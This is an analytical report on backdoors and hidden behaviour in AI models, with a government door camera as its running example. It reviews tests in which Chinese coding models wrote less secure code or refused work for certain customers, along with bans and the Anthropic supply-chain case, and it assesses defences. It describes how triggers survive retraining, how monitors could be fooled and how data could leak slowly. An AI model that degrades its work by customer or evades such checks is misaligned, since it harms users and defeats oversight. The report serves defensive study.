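*China's AI Is Spreading Fast. Here's How to Stop the Security Risks* (Fedasiuk, 2026) reports that by April 2025 the security firm Protect AI had identified more than 352,000 suspicious files across 51,700 models on Hugging Face. Fedasiuk cites this as evidence that backdoored models are an established problem. But a suspicious file is not necessarily malicious, and such scanners mainly look for dangerous code. The count shows that public model libraries need policing, but it is weak evidence of how many models have backdoors in their weights.

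Fedasiuk also describes a technique that Pillar Security disclosed in July 2025 for hiding malicious instructions in a widely used type of model file. An attacker could have used any of 1.5 million files this way, but that figure is not a count of actual attacks. Hugging Face declined to treat the technique as a security issue, so for now a camera manufacturer that downloads such a file has to check it for itself.

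### Do some models write worse code for certain customers?

Two companies have reported that language models developed in China write less secure software when the prompt mentions particular customers. Both companies tested models that generate code, not models inside devices, so their findings matter for the door camera mainly because its manufacturer might use such a model to write the camera's ordinary software. The findings also show how hard it is to explain a suspicious pattern in a model's behaviour.

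CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) examined DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model with 671 billion parameters. The security company ran the model directly, so no filter in DeepSeek's app could have affected the answers. It wrote 50 coding tasks and combined each with 121 irrelevant descriptions of the customer, such as "for a cybersecurity company based in Taiwan". It sent every combination five times, for a total of 30,250 prompts per model, and used a second language model to score the security of each answer.

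CrowdStrike found that DeepSeek-R1 produced vulnerable code in 19% of cases when the prompt described no customer, and in 27.2% when the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet. This is a relative increase of 43%, which CrowdStrike describes as almost 50%. The company also found that the code was significantly less secure when prompts mentioned Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China, or the Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority there.

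The Tibet figure is not strong evidence by itself. Each description produced 250 answers, so the comparison is between roughly 48 and 68 vulnerable answers. If the answers were independent, chance would produce a gap that large about once in 30 comparisons. Comparing around 120 descriptions with the baseline would therefore produce about four such gaps on average, even if the descriptions made no difference. The statistically significant results included several topics sensitive to the Chinese Communist Party, which is better evidence, but CrowdStrike has not published its statistical test or explained whether it allowed for so many comparisons.

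The judging model identified vulnerable code with 91% accuracy on 85 answers that a person had also scored. Its mistakes would explain the pattern only if they were more common for some customers than for others.

In a follow-up test, CrowdStrike asked DeepSeek-R1 for a complete website for a Uyghur community group. In one example, the model built a working site that did not check who was logging in, so anyone could open the administrator's page. Every repetition of the test produced severe vulnerabilities, while a similar site for a football fan club had much milder ones. DeepSeek-R1 also refused 45% of requests on behalf of Falun Gong, sometimes after writing a detailed plan.

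Booz Allen, a large American government contractor, published a broader comparison in June 2026. Booz Allen's *What’s in America’s Code?* (2026) covers four Chinese models and one American model, Claude Opus 4.6. The testers asked for the same software with and without a statement that it was for a US government agency:

- Qwen3-Coder's vulnerability score rose by 130%.
- MiniMax M2.5 and DeepSeek V4-Pro had smaller increases, one of 20% and the other of 5%.
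- Kimi K2.5's score did not change.
- Claude Opus 4.6's score fell by 18%.

However, country of origin was not a reliable guide to quality. Help Net Security's *The security questions around Chinese AI coding models in U.S. software* (2026) reports that Kimi, a Chinese model, had the lowest overall vulnerability score of the five, below the American model.

The technical appendix to Booz Allen's *What's in America's Code?* describes eight coding tasks, 27 customer descriptions, two languages and up to 15 repetitions. Four of the descriptions were harmless controls, such as a local restaurant. A separate refusal test used 20 prompts about sensitive government work, such as detecting a Chinese hacking group, and paired most of them with the same task directed at Russia. MiniMax refused 80% of the China-related tasks, Qwen 54%, Kimi 32%, DeepSeek 8% and Claude 2%. The Russian versions are a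 good control because a model that avoided military work in general would have refused both.

The appendix claims that every Chinese model refused the China version "in all cases", which contradicts refusal rates as low as 8%. It also says that Booz Allen scored only 1,016 of 3,389 runs for vulnerabilities because of refusals. That would mean 70% of all runs ended in refusal, but four of the five models refused far less often than that, even on prompts chosen to provoke refusals. Refusals can also distort the comparison, because if a model declines some tasks for only one customer, the scored tasks differ between customers.

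The 1,016 scored runs average about 200 per model, spread over many tasks and customers, and Booz Allen gives no margins of error. It also tested prompts that named a Chinese government agency as the customer, but did not publish the vulnerability scores for them. If Qwen wrote equally poor code for the Chinese agency, the cause would probably be something about government work in general rather than hostility to the United States.

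Booz Allen calls its results a snapshot from a single experiment and acknowledges that it has no proof that anyone introduced the flaws intentionally. But it describes the vulnerabilities as "highly obfuscated", which sounds like deliberate concealment. Its evidence is that standard scanners missed them, but scanners also miss many accidental flaws. The company sells AI evaluation services and technology work to the US government, so it could profit from the alarm. That doesn't make the figures wrong, but it is a good reason for an independent laboratory to repeat the test.

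### Malice, bias or accident

At least three explanations fit the coding results.

| Explanation | What would have happened | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Malice | The developer trained the model to write flawed code for chosen customers | Training examples or internal instructions that do this |
| Bias | Training on political rules also affected unrelated work | A clean model that shows the same change after similar political training |
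| Accident | Unusual details in the prompt distracted the model | An equal decline with unusual details that have nothing to do with politics |

CrowdStrike suggests the cause is "emergent misalignment", in which training for one narrow purpose causes bad behaviour elsewhere. Chinese rules require AI services to uphold "core socialist values", so the model may have learned negative associations with certain groups and then written worse code for them. CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained the model to write insecure code.

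Booz Allen saw signs of a similar process in the notes that some models write before answering. Its staff said in a webinar that a routine coding request for a US agency could lead to 70 to 150 lines of deliberation about Chinese policy, followed by worse code. They compared the code to a castle wall built with weak mortar rather than one with a secret gate, and said the root cause was hard to determine.

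The refusals are easier to interpret. Some contained references to Chinese law or the model's own content rules, and CrowdStrike found refusals even without any outside filter. This strongly suggests that the developers trained political limits into the models. But developers can intend to censor without intending to sabotage, so the refusals do not show that anyone planned the insecure code.

Write *E* for the observed pattern of insecure code. By Bayes' rule,

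P(malice | *E*) / P(bias | *E*) = [ P(malice) / P(bias) ] × [ P(*E* | malice) / P(*E* | bias) ]

The last fraction compares how well the two explanations predict the pattern. If both predict it equally well, the fraction is 1 and the test doesn't change what people believe. Whether an analyst sees sabotage or a side effect will then depend on whether they already distrusted DeepSeek.

The details slightly favour bias over sabotage. A saboteur would probably prefer a rare trigger with a reliable effect to a rise of eight percentage points that any security company can measure. But a saboteur might also value a small statistical effect because it is easy to deny.

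Anyone can download DeepSeek-R1's weights, but they don't show what its developers intended. Training records would be better evidence, if they were complete and genuine. The Unitree case shows that intent can remain in dispute even when investigators understand the software well enough to establish exactly what a hidden service did. For DeepSeek-R1, investigators have only an estimate of how often it writes bad code.

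### Bans on named models

Governments have restricted Chinese AI models without waiting for proof of intent. Taiwan and Australia barred DeepSeek from government devices in early 2025, citing security concerns. The US Navy also banned it, and the Pentagon banned it after discovering that employees were using it on work computers, according to Axios' *The U.S. government is treating DeepSeek better than Anthropic*. By June 2026 the Pentagon and some other US agencies had barred employees and contractors from using Chinese models on government systems.

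Virginia, Texas and New York have their own bans. Two federal bills would go further. The No DeepSeek on Government Devices Act would stop federal employees from using Chinese AI on government hardware, and the No Adversarial AI Act would extend the ban to all federal agency operations. Congress had passed neither when Fedasiuk described them in April 2026.

A common reason for these bans is that DeepSeek's own service stores data in China, where companies must cooperate with state intelligence work. This is a good reason to keep secrets out of the app, but it applies less to a copy of the model that runs on an agency's own computers and sends nothing out. The remaining concern with such a copy is how the weights might make the model behave.

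In July 2026 US officials also threatened sanctions against Chinese AI companies. *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) reports that the officials accused the developer Moonshot of large-scale distillation, which means training a model on a competitor's outputs. Their complaint was about intellectual property, not backdoors.

### The designation of Anthropic

In March 2026 the Pentagon designated Anthropic, the American company that develops the Claude models, a supply chain risk. This designation is a stronger measure than a ban on DeepSeek, which stops people from using one product on certain systems, because it can also oblige contractors to remove a company's products from their government work. DeepSeek had no such designation at the time.

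The dispute began over a contract, with Anthropic insisting that the Pentagon not use its products for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons (Liang, 2026, *Pentagon Labels AI Company Supply Chain Risk*). The Pentagon wanted to permit "any lawful use", and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accused the company of seeking a veto over military operations. Published accounts of the case do not mention any backdoor or security flaw in Claude.

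The Pentagon relied on two laws to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, and the courts reached different conclusions about them. The first, 10 U.S.C. § 3252, concerns the risk that an "adversary" will compromise a national security system. In August 2026 a federal court in California found the designation under this law invalid. *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* (Kelley, 2026) reports the judge's finding that Anthropic's products posed no meaningful threat to national security and that the Pentagon had unlawfully retaliated against the company.

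The second is the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act (FASCSA), which refers to the risk that "any person" may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the designation under this law. According to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026), the majority held that the law does not require hostile or malicious intent. The dissenting judge disagreed.

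Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the court asked only whether the Pentagon's decision was reasonable. The majority therefore did not need a technical finding. The evidence included Claude's refusal to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and Anthropic's statement that a possible military operation would violate its terms of use. The Pentagon feared that lives could be lost if the model refused to cooperate during an operation. This concern is about availability and resembles Booz Allen's complaint that MiniMax would not check the code of an American weapon system.

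The government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the military version of Claude after delivery. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the court considered it sufficient that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory supply updates. The same is true of nearly every company that sells an AI component, including the door camera's manufacturer. The law firm asks whether a cloud provider that threatens to cut off a customer for not paying would now also count as a supply chain risk.

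As of late November 2026, the California court's permanent injunction blocks the first designation, but the second remains in force. Contractors have to remove Anthropic's products only if the Pentagon directs them to in writing. Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026) reports that the government opposed the request on 18 November, and the court had not decided by 20 November. *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) considers a rehearing likely because since 2018 the full court has reversed three major rulings that favoured the government.

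### Blocking by origin or setting rules for everyone

Booz Allen wants the United States to block Chinese and other untrusted models by default from government and critical infrastructure. It argues that agencies should not use a model that nobody can prove trustworthy, and that removing one later could cost far more than avoiding it now. Replacing equipment from Huawei and ZTE, another Chinese telecommunications manufacturer, has cost the United States billions of dollars and is unfinished. Booz Allen adds that China already keeps American models out of its government.

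This argument is stronger than the company's test results. When inspection cannot rule out a backdoor, a buyer has to judge the product partly by who made it and who could pressure the maker. Chinese law can compel a company to help the intelligence services, and a foreign customer would probably never find out.

Fedasiuk replies that an outright ban would be unenforceable. Chinese open-weight models are available from dozens of sites, and a broad ban would also cover thousands of adapted versions whose developers have no connection with Chinese intelligence. These objections are strongest against a ban that applies to the general public. A ministry that buys forty door cameras can enforce a restriction through its contract, if the manufacturer discloses which model it built on.

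Bans also deprive defenders of useful tools. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with leading closed models, but their safeguards blocked the work because they could not distinguish defenders from attackers. According to Uren, Hugging Face then ran the Chinese model GLM 5.2 on its own hardware and examined more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days, without having to send sensitive data to another company.

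A restriction based on country of origin would not have helped Cylance's customers, whose antivirus model came from an American company. It also would not stop an outsider from poisoning the training data of an American or European manufacturer.

Fedasiuk therefore proposes minimum standards for every model distributed through American infrastructure, including records of its origin, automated scans for known signs of poisoning, and possibly an independent safety certificate. He also wants suppliers to disclose where they process data, and would bar federal contractors from using models that process it in countries designated as foreign adversaries. He concedes that no certificate can guarantee that a model has no backdoor. Another of his proposed tests measures how easily users can talk a model into harmful answers, which would be of little use to the owner of a door camera.

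How much a supplier's origin should matter depends on how well inspection detects backdoors. Suppose, for illustration, that one in 100 models from a distrusted supplier has a backdoor, compared with one in 1,000 from a trusted supplier. If inspection catches only 20% of backdoors, a distrusted supplier's model that passes has about a one in 125 chance of containing one, about eight times the risk of an uninspected model from the trusted supplier. If inspection catches 95%, the chance falls to about one in 2,000, making the inspected model safer than the uninspected one.

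Nobody has shown that inspection catches close to 95% of the backdoors a capable manufacturer might plant. For now, a ministry choosing door cameras has good reason to consider who made the model and which laws that maker must obey. But it should ask a domestic supplier for the same records and tests as a foreign one, because the domestic supplier may have built its camera on a downloaded model or may employ a dishonest engineer.

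## Can a device be secure with a component nobody understands?

A ministry that chooses its door cameras carefully may still buy one with a backdoor. It can limit the damage by designing the rest of the entrance on the assumption that the camera's model will sometimes be wrong. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, argue for this approach wherever failure would be serious. They think engineers cannot understand a learned component well enough to show it is free of faults, so they would trust it as little as possible and rely on simpler parts that engineers can check.

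### Least privilege and isolation

Under the principle of least privilege, each part of a system has only the access that its job requires. Isolation, for example with a firewall, enforces this limit from outside the part, so that someone who tampers with the part does not gain wider access. The door camera needs its sensor, the stored templates and a way to signal the lock, but not the internet, the ministry's other computers or the locks on other doors.

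The ministry could connect the camera only to a small door controller that accepts two messages, "open" and "stay shut", and operates one lock. A backdoored camera might still copy every visitor's face, but it would have no connection for sending the copies out. Staff could install updates by hand.

The component could still leak data very slowly. An uncompressed picture of a face takes about 300,000 bits, and each message to the controller carries one bit. With 500 visitors a day, sending one picture would take about 600 days, and the door would keep opening for the wrong people during that time. The component could leak data less conspicuously by slightly varying the delay before each answer, but the controller can hide these variations by acting only at fixed intervals.

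Isolation protects the pictures much less if the camera relies on the manufacturer's server to match faces, because then it has to send every face out of the building.

The ordinary parts of the system also have to be secure. Writing for CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, Lai and Spring point out in *Software Must Be Secure by Design, and Artificial Intelligence Is No Exception* that an attacker can change a model's output by compromising the system underneath it. For example, an intruder who can log in to the door controller with a default password can open the door without using a trigger.

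None of these limits stops the camera from admitting the wrong person. The camera is there to admit people, so it must be able to open the door, and the controller cannot distinguish a false match from a true one. The ministry can only limit the harm from a false match, for instance by letting the camera open an outer lobby but not the server hall.

### A simple checker that can overrule the model

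Engineers who build aircraft and robots often use a design called Simplex, which Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, describe. An advanced controller that nobody has verified normally runs the device. A monitor checks its commands and hands control to a simpler backup when necessary. Write *s* for the device's present state, *u* for the advanced controller's command and *R* for the states from which the backup can still keep the device safe. The rule is

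if next(*s*, *u*) is in *R*, carry out *u*

otherwise, carry out the backup's command

Suppose a drone flies at 20 metres per second towards the edge of its permitted airspace, and the backup needs 50 metres to stop it. If the monitor checks ten times a second, the drone covers two metres between checks, so the backup must take over at least 52 metres from the edge.

Simplex works even if nobody understands the advanced controller. This is a large advantage because *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) considers complete verification of realistic learned systems infeasible. *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically* (2025) describes Simplex as widely adopted in control applications.

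The original design requires engineers to prove in advance that the backup is safe. Mehmood and colleagues replaced this proof with checks during operation, so the backup can be a neural network too. In one of their case studies, neural networks controlled groups of F-16 aircraft and sometimes gave unsafe commands, but the checks provably prevented collisions.

In the traditional version, the backup keeps control permanently once it takes over. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) lets the advanced controller take control again, and also retrains it to behave more safely. If the device is under attack, a permanent switch lets the attacker disable the advanced controller by triggering the switch once, while switching back gives the attacker another attempt.

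Bloomfield and Rushby give a similar example of an unmanned aircraft that must stay inside a "geofence". A conventional navigation system checks the aircraft's position, and a conventional guidance system overrides the AI if the aircraft leaves the geofence. This works equally well against a fault or a backdoor in the AI, because the check depends only on the aircraft's position. However, an attacker can defeat it by feeding the navigation system false position signals.

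The door camera is harder to check because its task is perception. A checker would have to know who is at the door, which is what the model is there to determine. The same difficulty affects a drone that identifies vehicles or network equipment that decides which traffic is malicious.

| Possible harm | Simple outside control | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Camera sends pictures to an outsider | No network route out | Very slow leaks through permitted messages |
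| Camera opens other doors | Controller works one lock | Faults in the controller |
| Camera admits a stranger | None based on the picture alone | The whole risk |
| Drone leaves its airspace | Geofence | False position signals |
| Drone mistakes one vehicle for another | None based on the picture alone | The whole risk |
| Network model proposes an unsafe setting | Fixed list of forbidden settings | Harmful settings missing from the list |

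Sometimes engineers can change the task so that a simple check becomes possible. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest running an autonomous shuttle bus on its own isolated track, where it no longer needs sophisticated perception to avoid other traffic. At the ministry's door, visitors could present a staff card as well as their face. The door would then open only when

card *i* is valid, and *d*( *f_w(x)*, *e_i* ) < *t*

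The card reader uses ordinary cryptography, which specialists know how to review. An intruder who knows the camera's trigger would now also need a working card.

The card also reduces accidental matches. If a stranger has a one in 100,000 chance of matching any one template, the chance of matching somebody on a list of 500 staff is about one in 200. When the card selects a single template, the chance stays at one in 100,000.

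Simple checks can also cause problems. A card check can shut out staff who forget their cards, and Bloomfield and Rushby warn that a crude safety check in a self-driving car may brake too often or too abruptly. They recommend several layers, as in a nuclear power station, where a limitation system corrects small problems so that the emergency shutdown is rarely needed. Similarly, a security guard at the desk could deal with staff whose card and face don't match. The safe response also depends on the hazard. A lock that stays shut when the camera fails keeps intruders out, but if there is a fire, people inside need a way out that doesn't depend on the camera.

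### Two components instead of one

The ministry could install two cameras from different manufacturers and open the door only if both recognise the visitor. Write *A* and *B* for the events that each camera is compromised. Then

P(*A* and *B*) = P(*A*) × P(*B* given *A*)

If each of two cameras has a 1% chance of being compromised and the chances are independent, both are compromised in 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.01% of cases. If the second camera is also compromised in 30% of the cases where the first is, the figure is 0.01 × 0.30 = 0.3%. The second camera then reduces the risk to about a third of what it is with one camera, instead of a hundredth.

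Requiring both cameras to agree also makes it easier to keep staff out, since either camera can block the door. If the chances of compromise are independent, at least one camera is compromised in 1.99% of cases. With three cameras that decide by majority, an attacker would need to control two of them either to admit a stranger or to exclude staff. On the same assumption, at least two are compromised in about 0.03% of cases.

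The calculation therefore depends heavily on independence, which is hard to establish. Bloomfield and Rushby note that two systems that each fail once in 10,000 uses would fail together once in 100 million, if their failures were independent. Confirming that figure by testing would take about 300 million trials without a joint failure. They see no feasible way to do this and no strong reason to expect independence, because some situations are hard for every system. But they accept that combinations of different perception systems are generally more reliable than the individual systems.

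Experiments support their caution. In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson reported on 27 versions of one program, which students at two universities had written separately. Across a million tests, the versions failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), by Elliot Kim and colleagues, examined more than 350 language models. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Models with the same architecture or provider shared more errors, but the larger and more accurate models made similar errors even when both their architectures and providers differed.

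In 2013, Christian Szegedy and colleagues found that adversarial examples, images altered to fool one network, often fooled another trained on different images. An intruder could therefore design patterned glasses to fool one of the ministry's cameras and have some chance of getting past the other.

A shared base model is a more direct problem when it contains a backdoor. In *BadNets* (2017), Tianyu Gu and colleagues planted a backdoor in a network that recognised American traffic signs, then retrained it on Swedish ones. The retrained network's accuracy still fell by an average of 25 percentage points when the trigger was in the picture. Two camera manufacturers that adapt the same downloaded model could therefore inherit the same trigger, even if they have never dealt with each other. There seems to be no public figure for how many competing cameras share a base model, so the 30% above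 is only an illustration.

The ministry should therefore ask each manufacturer which base model, training data and chip supplier it uses before treating two brands as independent defences. A camera and a card reader are likely to be more independent than two cameras, because they use different information. For example, a visual trigger on a badge that fools a camera does not affect a card reader. The two devices could still share an installer or a door controller.

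Engineers also have to decide what happens when the components disagree. Bloomfield and Rushby describe the Uber self-driving car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. Its radar and laser sensors detected her more than five seconds before the collision, but the combined system kept changing its classification among "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other", so it never determined her path. Disagreement is easier to handle in a door, which can stay shut while somebody calls the guard.

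### Adding noise to the picture

Some defences try to make a backdoor useless without finding it. In their 2022 work on undetectable backdoors, Goldwasser and colleagues analysed one such defence, in which the defender runs the model on many copies of a picture, each with random noise added, and averages the answers. If the trigger is a delicate pattern, the noise should disrupt it.

Let *h* be a model that gives a score between −1 and 1, and let *h̃* be its average over noisy copies. The noise changes each pixel by a random amount with standard deviation *σ*. For any picture *x* and its triggered version *x′*, Goldwasser and colleagues prove that

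|*h̃*(*x*) − *h̃*(*x′*)| ≤ 3.84 · ‖*x* − *x′*‖ / *σ*

where ‖*x* − *x′*‖, the size of the trigger, is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. The bound holds for any model, including a malicious one. But the noise must be large compared with the trigger, and the possible loss of accuracy grows in proportion to *σ*.

A badge that covers 20 by 20 pixels of a greyscale picture and alters each by 0.5, on a scale from 0 for black to 1 for white, makes a change of size √(400 × 0.25) = 10. The score can never move by more than 2, so the bound is useful only if *σ* is above 19, and that much noise would obliterate the face. The bound is looser than necessary, but a tighter one would still require enough noise to ruin the picture. Jeremy Cohen and colleagues reported in 2019 that adding noise let them guarantee correct answers on 49% of ImageNet pictures against changes of size up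 to 0.5, a twentieth of the size of the badge's change.

The defender therefore has to know roughly how large the trigger is. An attacker who learns the noise level can choose a larger trigger, or use an error-correcting code so that the trigger survives the noise. The averaging also takes time, because by the paper's formula, estimating the average to within 0.1 with 95% confidence requires about 740 runs of the model for each face.

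Adding noise to a picture and averaging the model's answers also fails if the model is wrong about every picture near the original. For example, Irad Zehavi and colleagues altered a face recognition network so that it cannot tell two chosen people apart. If those two people are the intruder and the director, the network still matches every noisy picture of the intruder to the director, so averaging gives a stable wrong answer.

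### Removing a backdoor without finding it

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) avoids this problem by running the model on random inputs that may be far from the suspicious one. The paper compares the method to washing one's hands, which removes unseen germs and does no harm if there are none.

They illustrate it with a program that adds numbers modulo *n*, as a clock does with hours, but is wrong on a random 15% of inputs. To add *x* and *y*, the defender picks a random number *u* and uses the program to compute *x* + *u* and *y* − *u*, then to add the results. With *n* = 100, *x* = 20, *y* = 30 and *u* = 57, the intermediate results are 77 and 73, which add up to 50 modulo 100. The defender repeats this with other values of *u* and takes the most common answer. If somebody has rigged only the answer to 20 + 30, the rigging hardly matters, because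 the defender almost never uses the program to add those two numbers.

To apply the idea to a model, the defender needs to know how the correct outputs for different inputs are related. Suppose the relationship is linear with one input variable, and the model gives 11 at *x* = 5 and 17 at *x* = 8. A straight line through those points gives 7 at *x* = 3, whatever the model would output there. With many input variables, the defender chooses random points on a line through the suspicious input, repeats the calculation and takes the median.

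The paper proves results for three classes of relationship, where *n* is now the number of inputs:

| True relationship | What the defender does | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | Extends a line from two random points | Small errors can grow about 20*n* times in the basic version |
| Polynomial of degree *d* | Fits a curve through *d* + 1 random points on a line | Errors can grow roughly (*nd*²)^*d* times |
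| "Fourier-heavy" function of yes-or-no inputs | Uses the model to find which combinations of inputs matter, then measures their weights on trusted examples | The model must already be extremely accurate |

A Fourier-heavy function is a sum of terms that each depend on whether an odd or even number of certain inputs are "yes", with no term below a minimum weight *τ*. The class includes shallow decision trees and functions that depend on only a few inputs. An accurate model must contain all these terms, so an attacker cannot hide a term from the defender. But for yes-or-no answers, the model's error rate must be at most (*τ*/12)². For one class of functions with 100 inputs, *τ* is 0.02, so the model must be wrong on fewer than three inputs in a million.

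Where the security guarantee applies, the cleaned answers are essentially the same whichever sufficiently accurate model the attacker supplied, so the attacker gains nothing by choosing a malicious one. The defender only needs to submit inputs and see outputs, so the method would suit a sealed device. The defender can test the model's average accuracy, but generally has to assume that the true relationship between inputs and outputs belongs to the class of functions the method can handle.

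No one has shown that face recognition belongs to any of these classes, and no one knows how to work out whether a stranger is the director from the model's answers about random other faces. The proofs also assume that inputs are spread evenly over a simple range, which photographs of faces are not. Goldwasser and colleagues show that no such method can work for every kind of data more efficiently than training a new model, and they call their results preliminary evidence. The method is better suited to a sealed component with a simple task, such as converting sensor readings into a temperature, though a buyer could often write the formula for such a task directly.

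### Retraining and pruning

An owner with the weights can train the model further on clean pictures to try to erase the backdoor. This sometimes weakens it, as it did with the length trigger in *MetaBackdoor*, but an attacker can prepare for it. In the 2022 paper, Goldwasser and colleagues proved that anyone can rebuild a network with one extra layer so that it gives the same answers and standard retraining leaves it unchanged. This works because standard retraining adjusts each weight according to the effect of a small change to it, and the rebuilt network has enough redundancy that changing any single weight has no effect.

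A careful owner would notice that training had changed nothing and could reject the model. The theorem therefore shows that retraining gives no guarantee, but not that such a model would go unnoticed. There is also little evidence on how the other backdoors in that paper respond to further training or added noise. *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) built one of them but tested neither.

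Pruning removes neurons that are mostly inactive on clean inputs, because a backdoor may depend on those neurons. In *Fine-Pruning* (2018), Kang Liu and colleagues combined pruning with retraining and tested the combination on face, speech and traffic-sign recognition. In some cases, it reduced the attack's success rate to zero while lowering accuracy on clean inputs by only 0.4%. They also showed that an attacker who expects pruning can put the backdoor in neurons that are active on clean inputs. Pruning might work well against edits like Lazarus, which uses dormant neurons.

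Without knowing the trigger, the owner cannot check whether either treatment worked. The owner of a sealed door camera cannot try them at all.

### Replacing the model with a method people can read

The remaining option is to use a method whose steps people can inspect. The loss of accuracy varies greatly with the task. Cynthia Rudin argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019) that simple models often do as well as complicated ones when the data consist of meaningful items, such as a person's age or criminal record. For example, a list of three rules that uses only age, sex and earlier offences predicted reoffending about as accurately as COMPAS, a tool that American courts use and whose workings are secret.

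Pictures are different because a single pixel means almost nothing. Labeled Faces in the Wild is a standard test in which a program decides whether two photographs show the same person, so guessing gives 50% accuracy.

| Method | Year of method | Can people read how it works? | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eigenfaces | 1991 | Largely, because each face is a weighted sum of standard images | 60.0% |
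| High-dimensional local binary patterns | 2013 | In part, because people designed the features but training set how to combine them | 95.2% |
| FaceNet | 2015 | No, because it is a deep neural network | 99.6% |

The partly readable method made about 13 times as many errors as FaceNet, partly because it was trained on about 100,000 pictures and FaceNet on more than 100 million. The results are too old to show exactly how much accuracy a readable method would lose today, but they suggest that a fully readable face matcher would be far too inaccurate for the ministry's door.

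The ministry could instead replace face recognition with a card and a PIN. Reviewers can read that rule in full, though they would still have to trust the compiler and the chip it depends on. The card reader would almost never accept a forged card, but it could not detect whether an employee had lent both card and PIN to somebody else.

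## What must a sound assurance show?

The ministry has a door camera, a card reader, a small controller and reports from the manufacturer. Before anyone relies on the entrance, someone should explain in writing why it is secure enough. Engineers call this explanation an assurance case, and Bloomfield and Rushby divide it into claims, evidence and argument. A claim states a property of the system or its surroundings, for example that the controller can open only one lock. Evidence is an observation, measurement or experiment that supports a claim, such as a test in which the controller received thousands of malformed messages and never moved another lock. The argument shows how smaller claims establish larger ones, up to a single top-level claim.

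The top claim has to be specific enough for somebody to refute. According to *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), it should identify the system and model versions, the tasks, the operating conditions and the acceptable risk. "The camera is secure" identifies none of these. The ministry could instead claim that, with a particular model file and controller version, the server hall will not open to anyone without a working staff card, even if the camera's manufacturer is hostile. An inspector could refute that claim by getting in without a card.

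### Reasons the argument could be wrong

A defeater is a reason to doubt some part of the case. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases* (2024) distinguishes three kinds, and a laboratory's clean report on the door camera could face all of them:

- A rebutting defeater is a reason to think the claim is false, such as a stranger who got in last month.
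- An undermining defeater is a reason to distrust the evidence. Perhaps the manufacturer chose the test pictures.
- An undercutting defeater is a gap in the reasoning. The laboratory may have scanned the model correctly, but a clean scan does not establish that there is no backdoor.

Small doubts add up quickly. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, examined part of an argument that an advanced AI system would not help people carry out cyberattacks. The part had seven components, all of which had to be true. For 95% confidence in the whole, they needed about 99.3% confidence in each component, since

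0.993⁷ ≈ 0.95

Adding the seven doubts of 0.7% instead gives 4.9%, which is nearly the same answer. Hardly anyone could honestly claim 99.3% confidence that none of five million photographs is poisoned.

Barrett and colleagues note that several separate arguments might support a claim better than one. But *Organising Trajectory Evidence for Language-Model Agent Assurance* (2026) cites earlier work showing that diverse evidence is not necessarily independent. For example, if two laboratories test the camera with the same pictures from the manufacturer, any flaw in those pictures affects both tests.

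The probabilities are also hard to obtain. Barrett and colleagues had language models play a panel of experts, which makes the estimates easier to reproduce but not necessarily more accurate. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) describes calculating confidence as a research topic and says that many cases will probably end in a judgement such as "adequate". For the ministry, the more useful recommendation from Barrett and colleagues is to have outsiders look for flaws in the case, because developers have blind spots about their own systems.

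### Why a failure rate is not enough

Aviation sets the best-known target for reliability. Bloomfield and Rushby explain that catastrophic failures in an airliner must be so rare that nobody expects one in the lifetime of all aircraft of that type, or about one in a billion hours. If engineers know nothing else about a system, *n* hours without a failure give only about an even chance of another *n* failure-free hours. Showing that an airliner meets the target through testing alone would therefore take about 115,000 years.

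Engineers avoid this by examining the design first. If that examination makes them 95% confident that the system has no faults, *n* failure-free hours support a prediction of about 10*n* more. They can then put a few aircraft into service and use each year's record to justify operating for the next.

This reasoning breaks down when someone is trying to cause the failure. Let fail(*x*) be 1 if the door wrongly opens for picture *x* and 0 otherwise, and let P(*x*) be the chance that *x* occurs in ordinary use. Then

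failure rate in ordinary use = Σ_x P(*x*) · fail(*x*)

failure rate under attack = the largest fail(*x*) among pictures the attacker can present

If one badge pattern opens the door and nobody wears it by chance, the probability of a false match is practically zero in ordinary use and 1 when an attacker wears the pattern. Ten years without a false match would not change that, because the attacker may have waited.

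Bloomfield and Rushby warn that predictions from past operation assume that the future resembles the past. They also treat security and dependability together for their purposes. That works well for their advice on architecture, since a geofence stops both faulty and hijacked drones, but not for the statistics. Anyone making a security claim must specify what the attacker knows, what they can reach and how many attempts they get. *Assurance 2.0* (2020) reports that assurance cases served traditional safety systems well but floundered on machine learning and on applications with a security focus, and the door camera involves both.

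### Six claims for the door

| Claim | Opacity it deals with | Strongest evidence now available | Doubt that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
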